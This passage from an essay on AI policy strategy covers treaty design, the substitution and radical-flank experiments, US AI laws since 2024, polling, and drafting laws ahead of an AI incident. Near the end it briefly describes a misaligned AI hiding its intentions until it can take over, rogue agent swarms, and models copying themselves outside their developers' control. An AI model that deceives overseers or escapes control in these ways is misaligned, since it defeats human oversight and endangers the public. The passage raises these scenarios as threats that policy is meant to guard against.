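- **Trade restrictions.** Members limited trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was expensive.
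- **Substitutes.** Chemical companies developed replacements that they could sell, and a fund helped poorer countries to switch.

AI policy has parts of the first three. A new UN scientific panel on AI met for the first time in July 2026. MIRI's draft treaty would let a technical body update its definitions, and control of the chip supply could put countries that stay outside an agreement at a disadvantage. The fourth is mostly missing. CFCs were one product among many for the large chemical companies, which could sell customers other refrigerants instead. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier AI for nearly all their business, and customers who want a more capable model won't accept a less capable one as a substitute.

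The politics is also harder. Chesterman contrasts ozone with climate change, where scientists broadly agree about the problem but governments still struggle to act. He thinks AI is in a worse position than either, because it moves fast and there is no consensus.

### Easy promises

Downs and colleagues were responding to scholars who had noticed that countries nearly always keep their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish violations, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that rarely rehearses may make few mistakes because it has chosen easy music. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and may keep them because the treaties require little.

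They therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries have tariffs of 100% and would both gain by lowering them, but each would gain more by cheating. The deeper the agreed cut, the faster the temptation grows. To sustain a 5% cut, each country has to threaten to cancel the deal for two periods if the other cheats. Even a threat to cancel it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

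The Montreal Protocol looks shallow by this standard. Downs and colleagues cite research finding that it largely recorded reductions countries were already prepared to make. This is a fair criticism of the original cuts, but it doesn't explain the later phase-out. Downs and colleagues also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. This suggests that substitutes made governments willing to go further, and the treaty gave them a quick way to do it.

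The rules on oil pollution from tankers show how a weak agreement can become a strong one. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limits by a factor of three to thirty or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. Ports could detain ships without them, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule worked because violations were easy to see and expensive. Rules about chips would also be easier to check than rules about what companies do with them, but they would still need a serious penalty.

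For the same reason, it is hard to learn much from companies' compliance with today's AI rules. Many frontier companies already had a safety framework when California required one, so near-perfect compliance wouldn't show that they would also obey a 90-day speed limit. Anthropic's experience is more informative, because the company kept publishing its framework but weakened its far more demanding pledge to pause.

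Negotiators also have to choose between breadth and depth. Chesterman notes that human-rights agreements deliberately began with many members and light obligations. Downs and colleagues suggest that deep agreements often have few members because a small group can leave out countries likely to break the rules. A small group looks more promising for AI, since only a few countries have the chips to train frontier models. But it would have to include China, which Washington suspects is likely to cheat.

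### Does a mild policy lower support for a strong one?

In 2019, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities tested whether small steps replace stronger ones in climate policy. They asked people to imagine being policymakers who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only whether to have the tax, while others could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out.

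| Who took part | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before hearing of it | Support with the nudge available, or after considering it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people online: half read a mild description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
| The other half read about its effect on household costs | 46% | 38% |
| A later online group, who also read about costs | 45% | 26% |
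| A similar group, offered a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The two differences among the 800 people were not statistically significant, but the results as a whole are in the same direction. The pensions result rules out the simpler explanation that people dislike adopting two policies at once, because the nudge reduced support for the tax only when both dealt with the same problem. Considering the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge.

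Support for the tax rose when people learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions. Among people who considered the nudge first, 60% supported the tax without this information and 72% supported it with the information. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate*, reviews this and similar research and finds that such effects are often small and that campaigners can avoid them. Campaigners can be honest about how much a small step achieves, choose steps that closely resemble the policy they want, and present both as part of one larger goal. Asking people to save energy for the environment's sake can even raise support for environmental policy, whereas asking them to do it to save money can lower it.

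These findings probably apply in part to AI. The choices were hypothetical, and the tax would have raised people's own bills. Most voters wouldn't see any loss from a limit on training at first, so they would have less reason to choose an easier option. But politicians would do much of the substituting, and the effect was about as large among the policy graduates, over half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy.

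The remedy is easy to copy, and Amodei used it when he called the 14-day wait a small first step. A grand title for a voluntary agreement, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, could have the opposite effect.

### Do radicals help moderates?

People who campaign for a halt might help the supporters of milder measures by making them look reasonable, or might discredit them, as MacAskill fears. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people.

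Each participant first read about an activist group whose goals and methods the researchers varied. In the experiment on climate change, the group wanted to end the use of fossil fuels either within a year or, for cars and heating, over 15 years. It either marched peacefully, or damaged property and threw stones at cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment used the same design for animal rights.

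Radical methods made people like the first group less and the moderate group slightly more. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points. The increase was about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. Radical *goals* did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment.

That last result matters most for AI because MIRI and ControlAI have radical goals but pursue them with books, draft laws and meetings with politicians. So the experiments don't support the idea that calling for a halt makes audits look moderate. They also don't support MacAskill's worry that such calls put people off smaller measures, though his example was one very rich donor rather than an average member of the public.

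These findings are not a good reason for more extreme protest, even apart from the harm it does. In six other experiments, Willer and two colleagues found that extreme protest made people identify less with a movement's cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Simpson and colleagues didn't find this wider damage. But they warn that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast between them, and that opponents could persuade the public to see the groups as one.

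Newer evidence is also mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 people a fake newspaper article about a protest over sustainable food at a British university, and gave 455 people one about American protests against fracking. A radical group raised support for the moderates in the first experiment. In the second, it mainly lowered support for the radicals themselves.

### AI policy since 2024

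American AI policy began with a strong proposal rather than climbing steadily from weak rules to strong ones. SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He was using the substitution hypothesis against a bill stronger than anything the state has passed since.

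| When | What happened | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Opposition from much of the industry |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's disclosure law | The veto, and a report by experts Newsom had appointed |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act after weakening it | SB 53, which the final version resembles |
| Early 2026 | Illinois follows with SB 315 | The laws in California and New York |
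| June 2026 | President Trump orders a voluntary review of new models | Concern about hacking after Anthropic announced its Mythos model |
| September 2026 | Six companies promise outside audits, and Sanders and Casar propose a ban | The attack on Hugging Face |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes compulsory audits and a speed limit | The attack, and faster automation of AI research |

The state laws are good evidence that small steps lead to stronger ones. Companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, California made this compulsory the next year, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. But the laws required little that the leading companies weren't already doing.

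Incidents did more to bring stronger measures into the debate. Wiblin thinks nothing built more support in Congress than the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in June, before the attack, so incidents can't explain everything. But he didn't call for the industry to slow down until September.

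Incidents seem to have created the political will for the proposals, but much of their content came from earlier steps, including failed ones. SB 1047 had included compulsory audits, and New York's original bill had included a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. METR already had years of experience when companies needed independent evaluators.

Will and content haven't yet been enough to produce a law. The main binding laws on frontier AI all date from before the attack, and only pledges, bills and proposals have followed. A weak federal law could set policy back by overriding state laws. That substitution would be more direct than the one in the experiments, because it wouldn't depend on anyone feeling reassured.

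Small steps can also fade. The first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, led several governments to set up AI safety institutes. Chesterman writes that within two years the British and American institutes had new names and the summit had "action" in its title instead of "safety". Many who attended the 2025 summit thought it was more like an AI trade show than a meeting about managing AI.

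### What does the public want?

Wiblin says that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. The figure appears to come from a 2025 survey in which Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules. Some people may have chosen the first answer out of concern for their personal data. That answer also referred to keeping rules, although the US had very few at the time.

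Wiblin also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. But people can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular way of slowing it.

Another survey, of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, came closer to asking about a ban. It was run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. About 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Because the figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban, it is better evidence of support for a long pause than for a ban.

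Support might fall once opponents raised delayed medicines or Chinese competition. In the carbon-tax experiments, describing the effect on household costs cut support from 72% to 46%. A policy can also have broad support without mattering much to voters. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash at the November elections, so a politician could disappoint voters on AI and still win on other issues.

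### Preparing for a warning shot

If incidents create most of the political will, people who want strong laws should be ready for the next one. Wiblin thinks changing Trump's mind or overriding his veto will take another shock at least as great as those of 2026. The shock might be another rogue swarm of agents that interrupts services people use every day, or at worst a pandemic caused by AI. He thinks the willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater, and that many people should draft excellent legislation while there is still time to think.

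Wiblin expects the politics to be very different after such an event. So far, lawmakers have tried to improve safety while interfering with companies as little as possible. An angry public might want them to interfere. Many more politicians would get involved, and most of them would know little about AI. They would need a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence".

There is good reason to prepare carefully, because lawmakers in a hurry can easily write a bad law. Chesterman's example is America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act from the 1980s, which, read literally, threatened people with prison for sharing a password with a spouse. A hasty ban on superintelligence might similarly outlaw harmless software, or define its target so narrowly that companies could avoid it. People who prefer a speed limit have as much reason to prepare as people who want a halt, since whoever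 has a finished bill ready will have an advantage.

Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, and history supports the general idea. The First World War led to the League of Nations, the Second to the United Nations, and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But an institution created after a crisis may still work badly, as the League did, or take years to set up. The atomic agency opened in 1957, 12 years after the bombings.

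### What if the first serious failure is the last?

Survivors founded all these institutions, but if Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would be final, nobody will be left to pass the laws. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would also have a reason to behave well until it could take over, so the most dangerous systems might give the least warning. In the exercises run by Kokotajlo's group, agreements to shut AI down usually came too late.

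Suppose, using invented numbers, that having good drafts ready would raise the chance of an adequate law after a warning shot from 20% to 50%. Someone who sees a 70% chance of a clear warning that leaves enough time would expect the drafts to raise the overall chance of an adequate law by 21 percentage points. At a 10% chance of such a warning, the gain would be only 3 points. Drafting takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even then, but someone with the lower estimate has little reason to rely on it as the main plan.

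The events of 2026 support both sides. The attack on Hugging Face was a real warning from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, so at least some dangerous behaviour appears early. Yet five months later Congress had passed no law in response, and OpenAI's longest reported pause in training had lasted only weeks. Nobody can count on getting a warning that is frightening enough to change policy but still leaves people able to change it.

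Lawmakers could depend less on luck by passing some rules before the next incident and having them take effect automatically when a specified trigger is met. For example, a law could require companies to stop training a model if it copied itself outside their control, or if AI systems began to do most of the work of building their successors. Congress wouldn't then have to negotiate during an emergency, and people who think the danger is distant could accept strict rules that might never apply. The second trigger wouldn't require an accident, but somebody would have to notice that a company had reached it, which is another reason to have evaluators inside the companies first.
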